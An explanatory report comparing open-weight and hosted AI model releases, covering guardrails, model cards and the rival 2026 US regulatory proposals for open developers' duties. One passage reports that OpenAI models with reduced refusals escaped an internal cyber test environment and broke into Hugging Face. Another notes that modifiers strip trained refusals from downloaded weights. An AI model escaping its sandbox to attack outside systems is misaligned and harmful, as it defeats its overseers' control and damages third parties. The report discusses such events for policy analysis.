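# What developers of open AI models owe: intended uses and guardrails, compared with commercial providers

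## What a developer controls before and after releasing the weights

The AI models behind today's chatbots consist mostly of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts billions of them until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others offer hosted models, keeping the weights on computers they control and giving users access through an app or a programming interface (an API, to which other software sends requests). A company that sells access to a hosted model is a commercial provider.

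Commercial providers generally state what their models are for and add guardrails, a loose term for any measure against harmful use. People disagree about whether developers of open-weight models owe the public the same. Part of the disagreement is practical, because a developer that publishes its weights gives up several of the ways a commercial provider can enforce its guardrails.

### One model, two releases

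On 6 October 2026, the French company Mistral AI opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4, a model with about a trillion weights, through its API and promised to release the weights at the end of the month. The company published them on 29 October on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as Stanciuc reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

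Before release, a developer does much the same work whether or not it plans to publish the weights. It chooses the training data, trains the model to decline harmful requests (known as trained refusal) and tests the result. Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks between the preview and the release of the weights, and it reports that the model now refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, compared with about 95% for the preview. Mistral's figure is an average over the cyber prompts in three test sets, and it applies to the model as published, before anyone has altered it.

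Planning to release a model's weights can change how a developer tests it. Mistral planned to give security experts and government authorities a version of Large 4 with fewer safety restrictions before releasing the weights, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models from China* ("Le Chonk" is the model's nickname). This is sensible, since some people who download a model will use it without its restrictions. OpenAI did something similar in 2025, when it delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for extra safety tests and trained a copy to carry out malicious tasks, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*.

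A hosted preview can serve as a test. A 2024 report on open weights by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, describes "staged release", in which a developer widens access step by step so that risks can emerge at one stage before the next begins. The report also quotes an estimate that substantial research of this sort takes weeks, months and sometimes years. Mistral's preview lasted 23 days, and the company changed the model during that time, so the version the public tried differed slightly from the one it could later download.

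While Large 4 was available only through the API, Mistral had control over every request. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) says that a provider in this position can monitor requests, limit their rate, check who its users are and block them at any time. The provider can also add filters, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block some of them. And it can fix the model for all users at once. In September 2026, for example, it emerged that people had used Claude, a model from the US company Anthropic, in ways that could support work on biological weapons. Anthropic could ban the accounts and strengthen its safeguards because it hosts the model, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

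A provider can even withdraw a model entirely. In June 2026, a US directive restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *tech extra the model you downloaded*, in the newsletter siliconsandstudio, Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Mistral has none of these powers over a copy of Large 4 on somebody else's computer. It could only attach a licence to the file. The licence permits further training and commercial use, but anyone who wants to offer the model to others as a service needs a separate commercial licence, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports. That clause looks designed to protect revenue, though it also gives Mistral a contract in which it could set conditions for resellers. Some developers also write behavioural or ethical rules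 into their licences. NTIA notes that these can be hard to enforce, and a developer that cannot see who is running its model will seldom learn of a breach.

Release is also irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that once weights are public, nobody can recall all the copies. Hugging Face can take a model down, which the report describes as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but a motivated person can look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere. NTIA recounts that Mistral published its earlier Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no platform governs and whose designers meant it to escape control by any one party.

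Mistral can publish a corrected Large 4 whenever it likes, but it cannot make anyone install it, just as it cannot enforce a recall. For many users, being able to keep the same version is part of the appeal. Solaiman and colleagues list this stability among the benefits of running a model locally, whereas a hosted model can change without notice.

A model's size partly limits who can use the copies. According to news.at, all the examples in Large 4's documentation run it on eight graphics processors, and Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the processors for a smaller open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, cost $200,000 or more. Many users will rent the machines instead. NTIA observes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which it considers relevant to whether legal means such as takedown requests can work. The developer therefore can't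 recall the copies, but some of their use still passes through companies that a court or regulator can reach.

### Which guardrails go with the download

How much protection a downloader receives depends on where each guardrail sits.

| Where it sits | Examples | In a hosted model | After a download |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the weights | Choice of training data, trained refusals | The provider maintains it and can retrain the model | Comes with the file; whoever holds the file can alter it |
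| In separate software | Filters on requests and answers | The provider can run it on every request | Comes along only if the developer publishes it too, and works only if the deployer installs it |
| In the service | User accounts, rate limits, logs, monitoring, bans | The provider operates it | Stays behind; a deployer can build its own for its own users |

Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA describe the resulting gap in joint guidance for companies, which Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) summarises. Open-weight models often arrive as bare files, and the safeguards that a provider would run "are no longer universally enforceable". A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can still filter, log and restrict access as strictly as any commercial provider. The guidance advises companies to keep such layers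 because they can update them faster than anyone can retrain and redistribute weights. But the hospital's filters protect only its own system, and a stranger can download the same file and run it without them.

Even guardrails built into the weights last only as long as the people who hold the weights leave those guardrails alone. Modifiers have published many copies of open-weight models with the refusals removed, and the guidance warns that ordinary adaptation can also weaken protections unintentionally.

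The layers also complicate comparisons between open and hosted models. When a hosted chatbot declines a request, the user usually cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request. Solaiman and colleagues point out that an interface can hide the layers on top of a model and so skew people's view of how the model performs. A test that compares a hosted product with downloaded weights therefore compares a model plus its added layers with a model alone.

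### What an intended-use statement contains

Guardrails act on the model or its users, while an intended-use statement only provides information. It covers what the model is for, what it is not for, and where it is known to fail. Developers usually include it in the model card, a document published with the model. NTIA describes model cards as a way to set out a model's technical details, intended uses and performance in tests, including "red-teaming", in which testers try to make the model misbehave. NTIA recommends such documentation for both closed and open models.

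NVIDIA's card for an earlier Mistral model, *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, describes the model as suited to chat, following instructions and agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), and lists scientific work and complex business workflows among its uses. This covers the first part of a statement, the intended uses. The other two parts, unsuitable uses and known weaknesses, require more from a developer. For an imaginary medical note-taking model, they might read: "This model is not intended for choosing a treatment without a doctor's review. It makes more errors in recordings with several speakers." A deployer can then add a review step or keep the model out of group consultations.

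A developer may also use the card to leave some testing to its readers. In *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B*, the card for a smaller model, NVIDIA advises anyone who builds the model into a system to test it further with data from their own use. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every such use, which is one reason intended-use statements for these models tend to be broad.

An acceptable-use policy lists forbidden uses, and developers ask users to accept it through the licence or the terms of service. A commercial provider can enforce its policy by closing accounts. The developer of a downloaded model has to rely on the licence, and can take an offender to court only if it can find them.

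### Who handles a model after release

With a hosted model, one company may train the model, run it and deal with its users. A downloaded model typically involves several parties. The developer trains it and publishes the weights, and a hosting platform such as Hugging Face distributes them. A modifier alters the model, often by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples), and uses the result or passes it on. A deployer uses the model in a product or an organisation.

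These are roles, and one company can fill several of them. NVIDIA offers Mistral's Large 3 with a notice that it neither owns nor developed the model. NVIDIA also publishes its own model family, Nemotron. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* explains that some Nemotron models start from weights released by the Chinese company Alibaba or the US company Meta. For those models, NVIDIA is both a modifier and a developer. Mistral, which also develops models, began offering customers one from the Beijing company Z.ai in August 2026, Cybernews reports.

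Each time a model changes hands, it can be separated from its documents and safeguards, so the Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance advises deployers to establish where a file came from before they study how it behaves. Before release, a developer can sign the file cryptographically so that recipients can check that their copy matches the original. This catches altered files passed off as the original, but it does not stop anyone from making an altered version. Developers can also embed identifying patterns in the weights to trace copies later, though Bengio and colleagues describe making these patterns survive modification as an unsolved problem.

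### Open weights, open source and commerce

People often call downloadable models "open source", but most of them are not. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all, through hosted models and models with downloadable weights, to models whose developers release weights, training data and code with no restrictions on use. Only the last kind is open source in the full sense, though legal definitions vary. Most open-weight developers withhold the data and the training code, and some add licence conditions. Mistral Large 4 has a condition on resale, and the card for Mistral Small 4 lists how Mistral collected the training data as "Undisclosed".

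What a developer owes depends partly on whether it releases the training data and code along with the weights, because weights alone reveal little about how a model was made. Suppose a developer says it removed dangerous material from the training data. An outsider with the data and code could check this, but one with only the weights would have to question the model and infer the answer. Outsiders therefore depend more on documentation when a developer publishes only the weights.

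A developer of open models can also be a commercial provider. Mistral sells API access to models that it also gives away. Google releases the Gemma models and Meta releases the Llama models, and both companies also sell access to models. OpenAI, whose business is based on hosted models, released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open weights since 2019. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI were among dozens of companies that signed a letter supporting open-weight AI in July 2026, although both offer mostly closed models, while Anthropic did not sign.

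It makes more sense to compare releases than companies. OpenAI has the staff and money to test gpt-oss as thoroughly as its hosted models, but it cannot ban a user who runs gpt-oss at home. A university group that publishes a small model also cannot ban users who run it themselves, and it has a much smaller budget. A rule for "open developers" would cover both despite this difference in resources.

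A developer that publishes weights has full control over the model before release and very little afterwards. This raises the question of what the developer should do about intended uses and guardrails, and the empirical question of what guardrails achieve once strangers have the weights. A duty to add guardrails is worth more if they stay in place after release, or if they at least stop the many users who will never try to remove them.

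## The view that equally capable models should carry the same duties

One view is that open developers' duties should depend only on what their models can do. On this view, two models that could give the same help with a cyberattack should go through the same tests before release, whether the developer plans to sell access or publish the weights. The view's most prominent supporters run companies that mainly sell hosted models.

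Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a company post on 27 July 2026 that all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory safety testing before release. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had just come close to the best US models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was weighing action against such models. Critics took Anthropic's absence from the industry letter defending open weights as a sign that it was protecting its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and argued that forbidding US companies to use Chinese ones would do nothing to stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate US companies.

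### The argument

Supporters of this view argue that how much a model can help an attacker depends on what the model can do, and that the victim is harmed just as much whether the attacker downloaded the model or used it through a commercial service.

A developer gives up most of its control over a model when it publishes the weights. Amodei therefore thinks open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones, wherever they come from.

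On this view, exempting open models from testing before release would remove a check from the models that have the fewest checks afterwards. It would also let a company that expected a bad result avoid the test by publishing the model's weights.

This is a good argument against an exemption, but it doesn't quite show that the duties should be identical. If open developers lose control of a model when they release it, one could just as well conclude that they owe more beforehand. Amodei doesn't settle the question, writing that any extra risk from open models "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

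The same reasoning applies to closed models. In July 2026, OpenAI models running with reduced refusals in an internal cyber test escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) points out that closed weights did not prevent this, so a rule aimed only at open models would not have covered it. A test before release would not have prevented it either, because the break-in happened during testing.

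### Attack and defence in biology

Testing before release matters most where the damage can't be repaired later. Amodei doubts, especially in biology, that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, as supporters of open weights often argue. He worries that sufficiently capable models could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. A software company can often send out a fix within days of learning of a flaw, but a vaccine has to be developed, manufactured and given to millions of people.

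Amodei presents this as a worry and gives no measurements of how fast either side could move. He wants testing to settle the question, but while testing a model can show how much it helps with dangerous tasks, it cannot show how long a country would take to vaccinate its population. Still, a plausible worry is enough to justify a test, whereas stopping a release would take stronger evidence.

### Where the threshold would lie

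Amodei's post does not define "sufficiently capable". Anthropic (2026) had given figures a month earlier in its Advanced AI Framework, a proposal written mainly for the US government. The framework would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year.

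These figures measure computing power and company size, which are only stand-ins for capability. A lab that trained a model with 10²⁶ operations, earned $300 million and spent $800 million on research would be exempt no matter what its model could do. Developers that give their weights away may also earn less than companies selling access to equally capable models, so the revenue test could exempt some of the releases that worry Amodei. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

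Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a capability threshold on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Amodei welcomes industry proposals of this kind in his post. Hassabis calls for a US standards body similar to FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates Wall Street under government oversight. The body would choose benchmarks, update them regularly and decide which scores make a model "Frontier-class". The rules could apply to models from any country, open or closed, but models below the threshold would be exempt. Hassabis gives no scores, so nobody can yet tell which open-weight models the rules would cover.

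OpenAI also wants rules based on capability. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI, a testing centre in the US Commerce Department, evaluate the most capable models before release, but gives no figure for "most capable". In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane later wrote on OpenAI's behalf that the requirements should apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. He warned against "open-weights policy by another name" and argued that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier.

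| Proposal | Models covered | Who tests | What a bad result leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models above 10²⁵ operations from developers above a revenue or spending limit | The developer, with a review by an independent evaluator | Options include fines and a bar on further releases |
| Hassabis | Models above benchmark scores that the standards body sets | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nothing binding at first; later, no access to the US market |
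| OpenAI | The "most capable" models, with no figure given | CAISI | Recommendations; the developer decides and publishes its response |

Most open developers would have no duties under any of these proposals, which focus on severe risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. For example, the developer of a small medical note-taking model would not have to say where the model makes mistakes.

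Developers above the line would have to document their models. Anthropic's framework requires a system card (a long model card) that covers a model's capabilities, limitations and intended behaviour. An open developer can write one as easily as a commercial provider can. A developer would also need a new card when it deploys a model with much weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar capability had. This requirement would plausibly apply to a company that publishes the weights of a model it had previously only hosted.

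### What happens to a model that fails

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares AI models to aircraft, which US regulators can stop from flying. He wants the government to be able to have an unsafe model's release "blocked or reversed", though only a hosted model's release can be reversed.

Some remedies in Anthropic's framework have the same limitation. A government agency would review developers' published documents and the evaluators' findings. If it found a significant risk of catastrophe, it could fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further covered models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, order it to restrict access to models already in use. A developer could not carry out that last order once people had downloaded the model's weights. And if the agency first sees the system card on release day, it has no time to act before people copy the weights, so it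 would have to make its decision about an open model before release.

Anthropic has since drafted a federal bill that would make it hard for the government to block a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model. A developer could therefore get worrying test results and still be free to publish the weights.

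OpenAI's June proposal gives the government less power. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. If CAISI's findings arrived afterward, a commercial provider could still act on them, but an open developer could only warn people who had already downloaded the model.

Under Hassabis's plan, laboratories would at first voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, passing them would become a condition of entering the US market. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions why foreign companies would submit to US approval when the only incentive Hassabis offers is market access. The problem is worse for open weights, because a laboratory can publish them abroad and people anywhere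 can download them. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it would also serve China's interests.

None of this is US law yet. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that were before Congress in December and would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

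### The charge of regulatory capture

Supporters of equal duties have an obvious commercial interest. Every capable model that people can download for free competes with Anthropic's hosted models. David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former AI czar, accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to suit itself. He says Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would drive out start-ups and open models.

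Kahn (2026) recounts the dispute in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Sacks predicts that models would wait for approval in queues like those at the DMV, the offices where Americans get their driving licences. He also expects the US to fall behind China, which he says would not adopt the same constraints. He objects to concentrating control as well, calling frontier AI "too powerful to centralize".

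Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. He said he wanted to leave room for open-weight models while addressing their specific risks.

The exemptions are a good answer for small developers, since a university group would have no test to pay for. They do less for a large open developer close to the frontier, which is also the kind of competitor that most threatens Anthropic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

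Anthropic's interest is a good reason to care who sets the threshold, though it doesn't make the company's argument wrong. Mishcon de Reya thinks a capability threshold with exemptions for smaller developers is the right structure, but says AI laboratories should not set the level alone. Hassabis wants a board with an independent majority and seats for open-source representatives, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). But industry would probably provide most of the money, and the leading laboratories would be consulted on the first tests. In September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning their own standards authority (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). If these companies also set the threshold, Sacks's charge would be much harder to answer.

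### Whether an open model could pass

Critics can also object that the same rule would affect open and hosted models very differently. Two companies might have identical models capable of helping with a serious cyberattack. One hosts its model behind filters, identity checks and monitoring, while the other publishes the weights. Anthropic's framework assesses the risk of models "as deployed", taking safeguards into account, and OpenAI's proposal also counts safeguards. The hosted model might therefore pass while the open one fails.

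Supporters can reply that the results differ because the risks differ. If testers ignored safeguards, they would fail the hosted model for a danger its provider had contained, and providers would have less reason to build safeguards. On this reading, "the same duties" means that every developer must reduce the remaining risk below the same level. A developer whose model failed as a download could still offer it as a hosted service.

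That standard is reasonable but ignores what people lose when a model is available only as a service. Mishcon de Reya uses open-weight models when confidential data cannot leave a client's systems, and for authorised security tests that commercial providers' models often refuse to help with. The test in Anthropic's framework is whether a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe, without weighing that risk against such benefits. This is easy to defend for a model that could help start a pandemic, but harder for one whose cyber skills help both attackers and defenders.

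Amodei says that modular training, which Anthropic and the company AE Studio have researched, may make open-weight models safer. If methods like this work, open developers could meet the common standard without giving up open release. If they don't, a rule that treats all models alike would in practice restrict the most dangerous ones to hosted services, though perhaps not for long. Mishcon de Reya expects closed weights to delay the danger at best, since open alternatives will improve and well-funded attackers can train their own model or steal one.

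## The view that responsibility lies mainly with those who use and deploy the model

Many supporters of open weights think responsibility for harm should fall mainly on the people who use or deploy a model. Suppose a bank builds a loan adviser on a model it has downloaded. The bank knows its customers, writes the adviser's instructions and can read every conversation, whereas the developer may not know the adviser exists. These supporters therefore see little sense in asking the developer to supervise the adviser as a commercial provider supervises its own service.

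### The July 2026 letter

The best-known statement in favour of open weights is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July. Nvidia's copy shows that it began with 25 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that it had 235 by 2 August. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

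The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including the developer's loss of control and the difficulty of tracing or reversing altered copies. But they think prohibiting open weights is the wrong response and argue that openness can make AI safer.

One of their reasons is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable capability. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a hosted model's guardrails can block defensive work, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to help it investigate the July break-in. Providers could partly solve this problem by giving trusted researchers special access. Some already do so for defensive research, but in Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, a Cambridge researcher says that academics who study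 attacks find such access much harder to get. Amodei replied to the letter that wide access may help attackers at least as much as defenders.

The signatories also argue that outside scrutiny improves safety, as it has for open-source software. Huxiu's *微软等25家机构联名公开信支持开放权重AI模型* (2026), a Chinese commentary, calls this a weak analogy. A programmer can read source code line by line, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, so outsiders can test an open-weight model but cannot understand it as they would a program. Testing is still useful, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that open weights allow the deeper inspection that several kinds of safety and security research need.

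Finally, the signatories warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. For example, a single order from the Commerce Department triggered Anthropic's worldwide suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts. Nobody could have switched off downloaded copies this way, which is an advantage for a hospital that depends on the model but a drawback if the model turns out to be dangerous.

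The letter argues against restricting open weights but doesn't address who should be held responsible when someone misuses them. A government could accept every claim in it and still require developers to state their models' intended uses. Other writers have made most of the case for placing responsibility on users and deployers.

### Responsibility without control

The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits, argues that each party should manage the risks it is best placed to reduce. It was responding to draft guidance on misuse from NIST, the US standards agency. The draft recommended that developers be able to withdraw access to a model, monitor its use and moderate its behaviour after release. An open developer can't do any of this for copies that other people run. It also can't trace misuse back to its source, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*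 (2026) points out. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) concludes that duties covering downstream use are very hard, "if not impossible", for open developers to meet.

Developers also do not know how people will use their models. The AI Alliance compares summarising a restaurant's lunch menu with summarising threats from a terrorist organisation. The technical task is the same, but a mistake in the second could be far more serious, and only the deployer knows which job the model is doing.

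Ben Brooks, who used to lead public policy at Stability AI, points out in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) that others besides developers and deployers can prevent harm. Banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can fix software flaws, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. A model's guardrails are then one barrier among several, and a harmful answer does not lead directly to a harmful act.

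The best objection to this view is that the developer chose to give up control. It alone decides how to train the model, how thoroughly to test it and whether to publish the weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) explains that negligence under US law can already include failing to take due care against crimes that other people will foreseeably commit. Such a case would be hard to prove, though, because the victim would have to show that the release caused the harm, even though someone else deliberately misused the model.

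Defenders of open developers can answer that almost any general-purpose tool will foreseeably help some criminal. This reply is fair if a developer knows only that misuse is possible, but it is much weaker if the developer's tests showed that the model could help with a specific, serious attack, or if the developer skipped tests that would have shown this.

The view also works better for some harms than for others. The AI Alliance notes that misuse can be an accident by an inexperienced deployer or a deliberate attempt to cause harm. If the bank's loan adviser misleads customers, they know whom to complain to, and a regulator can order the bank to fix it. Someone who uses a downloaded model to plan an attack may be impossible to identify, so making that person responsible may leave nobody accountable. Licence terms don't solve this. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use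 of Meta's open-weight models despite an explicit ban in the licence, and concludes that developers must build accountability into how they release models.

Even well-meaning modifiers are hard to supervise because there are so many of them. Brooks says that by August 2025 people had shared over 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen models. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) says that rules aimed directly at modifiers would let a regulator act against a risky change, but would also give the regulator far more to oversee. Putting all the duties on the original developer fails too, since that developer is unlikely to foresee every risky modification.

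Some of the responsibility could fall to companies between the developer and the user. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that platforms that distribute or run models should regularly publish usage figures, since they can count downloads and users. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) would go further by making commercial distributors, cloud providers and fine-tuning services liable for foreseeable harm from missing or defective safeguards. However, none of these companies can see a model that someone runs on a private machine.

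Developers can't control a model once others have downloaded it, so they have no duty to monitor, recall or switch off those copies. They are still responsible for poor training, careless testing or a reckless decision to release the model, because they control all three.

### Rules designed for hosted services

Brooks also argues that regulation can be unfair to open developers. Regulators often require "reasonable care" without defining it, and he says the emerging standards mainly reflect what closed developers do. A commercial provider can comply with an export rule by blocking certain users, and can reduce its legal risk by monitoring for abuse. An open developer may be able to comply with the same rule only by keeping the weights private. Many laws exempt cheaper models, but Brooks argues that an open developer loses this exemption just as its model becomes competitive with the best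 hosted ones.

The Brookings commentary reaches a similar conclusion and warns that a market with only a few closed providers would concentrate power. This could happen without anyone intending it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that the few people who have proposed policies incompatible with open weights treat the loss of open weights as collateral damage.

Brooks accepts, however, that an open model is easier to misuse than an equivalent closed one, and that access controls and filters have measurably lowered risk at OpenAI and Anthropic. Regulators can also avoid much of the problem by choosing duties that don't depend on hosting, such as testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, which takes about the same work whether or not the developer publishes the weights.

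By contrast, the White House's plan for voluntary reviews of advanced models exempts open ones, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption suits some of the letter's signatories. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* explains that open-weight models spread demand for Nvidia's chips beyond a handful of large laboratories. Companies on both sides of this debate thus stand to gain from the rules they favour.

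Brooks would allow restrictions on an open model only if there were confident evidence of an unacceptable risk and less burdensome measures could not reduce it. The letter's signatories similarly want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This would guard against bans based on speculation, but it could mean waiting until the harm has happened, when nobody can withdraw the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) instead argues that because release is irreversible, everything a developer does beforehand matters more.

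The evidence can also change quickly, so a judgement about one generation of models may not hold for the next. In August 2025, Brooks wrote that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". R Street Institute's *Model Panic* recounts that the following April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which had found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Mythos was a hosted model, and finding flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, so its findings don't prove that open models cause serious harm.

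### Foreign models

People can still download capable models from elsewhere if American developers restrict theirs. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting US developers would probably not stop malicious actors abroad from obtaining similar capabilities. The R Street Institute, which opposes such restrictions, asks whether limiting access to one provider's model controls a capability or only makes some people look for it elsewhere. Brookings worries that rules penalising open models at home would hand leadership in them to other countries.

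Chinese models are popular. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that Chinese models took the top three places in October, and that Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. OpenRouter's figures don't cover the whole market, since they leave out people who use ChatGPT or buy access directly from a provider. But the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found, in a joint report published in November, that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models.

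These figures don't show that safety duties drove Americans to Chinese models. According to the committee, Americans use them because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models, and because no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* gives the example of the AI assistant Lindy, which moved from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to a DeepSeek model to save money. During this period, US federal law required no safety tests before release.

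The argument's strength therefore depends on the duty. It has some force against a rule that would stop American companies from publishing models no more dangerous than those already available. It has almost none against requiring intended-use statements, because no company is likely to cancel a release to avoid writing one.

It also fails for a developer that would be the first to publish the weights of a model with some dangerous capability. The AI Alliance wants NIST to judge models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing technology. By that standard, a model that matches one already online adds little risk, but the first open model with a dangerous capability could add a lot. Astral Codex Ten puts the best open-weight models about six months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, a leading developer that withholds its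 weights might delay wide access by only a few months, though security teams could use that time to fix flaws.

Governments can also act against foreign models without restraining domestic ones. In November 2026, the US issued rules limiting remote access to advanced American chips, partly to slow the training of Chinese models, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Such rules may hinder future models but can't remove those people already have.

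### The duties that supporters accept

Supporters of this view still think developers have some responsibilities. The AI Alliance says open developers should identify the most significant misuse risks, red-team their models and fine-tune them for safety before release. Developers should also give deployers user guides and safety tools, collect reports of harmful outputs and reward people who find security flaws. These were suggestions for voluntary guidance, so a developer that ignored them would face no penalty.

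If necessary, Brooks would go further and let governments require frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with a public testing body and document why they decided to release the model. He sees few good public-interest objections to this. His position on testing is close to Amodei's, although Brooks wants openness to remain the default and would demand strong evidence before anyone blocked a release.

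*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) would protect open developers from liability for other people's misuse only if their models, as developed, do not encourage it. It would not protect developers who knew or had reason to suspect that their training data or model was illegal. The Brookings commentary calls the complaint that open models lack guardrails "fair" but doesn't say what developers should do about it.

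Placing more responsibility on deployers makes good documentation more important, because a developer that expects them to manage the risks should at least tell them what those risks are. The bank can't judge whether a model is suitable for loan advice if the developer doesn't say what it tested and where the model fails. Kapoor and colleagues want open developers to state which safety practices they have carried out and which they are leaving to others. Model cards often leave this unclear. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that the cards can pass on information but cannot divide responsibility between developers and deployers.

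## The view that open developers owe different duties, most of them before release

Some writers would divide responsibility according to who controls each decision. They ask more of an open developer before release than of a commercial provider, because the open developer can do so little afterwards, and they don't expect it to supervise a model it can no longer see.

Dries Buytaert, the founder of Drupal, an open-source program for running websites, sets out the principle in *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on his site dri.es. A model's developer controls its training, its testing and the decision to release it. A hosting platform controls what it tells people about a file's origin, and a company that builds a product controls which data and tools the model can reach. When something goes wrong, Buytaert looks for whoever could still have prevented it, and more than one of them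 may qualify.

Drupal already works this way. The project is responsible for how it handles security flaws, but not for a fraudulent website that somebody builds with its code. Its security team prepares a fix for a flaw in private, then publishes an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade.

Buytaert once wanted a software regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves each drug for particular uses. He dropped the idea because a general-purpose model has too many uses, and he now prefers the way governments regulate cars, with separate rules for manufacturers, drivers and the bars that serve drivers alcohol.

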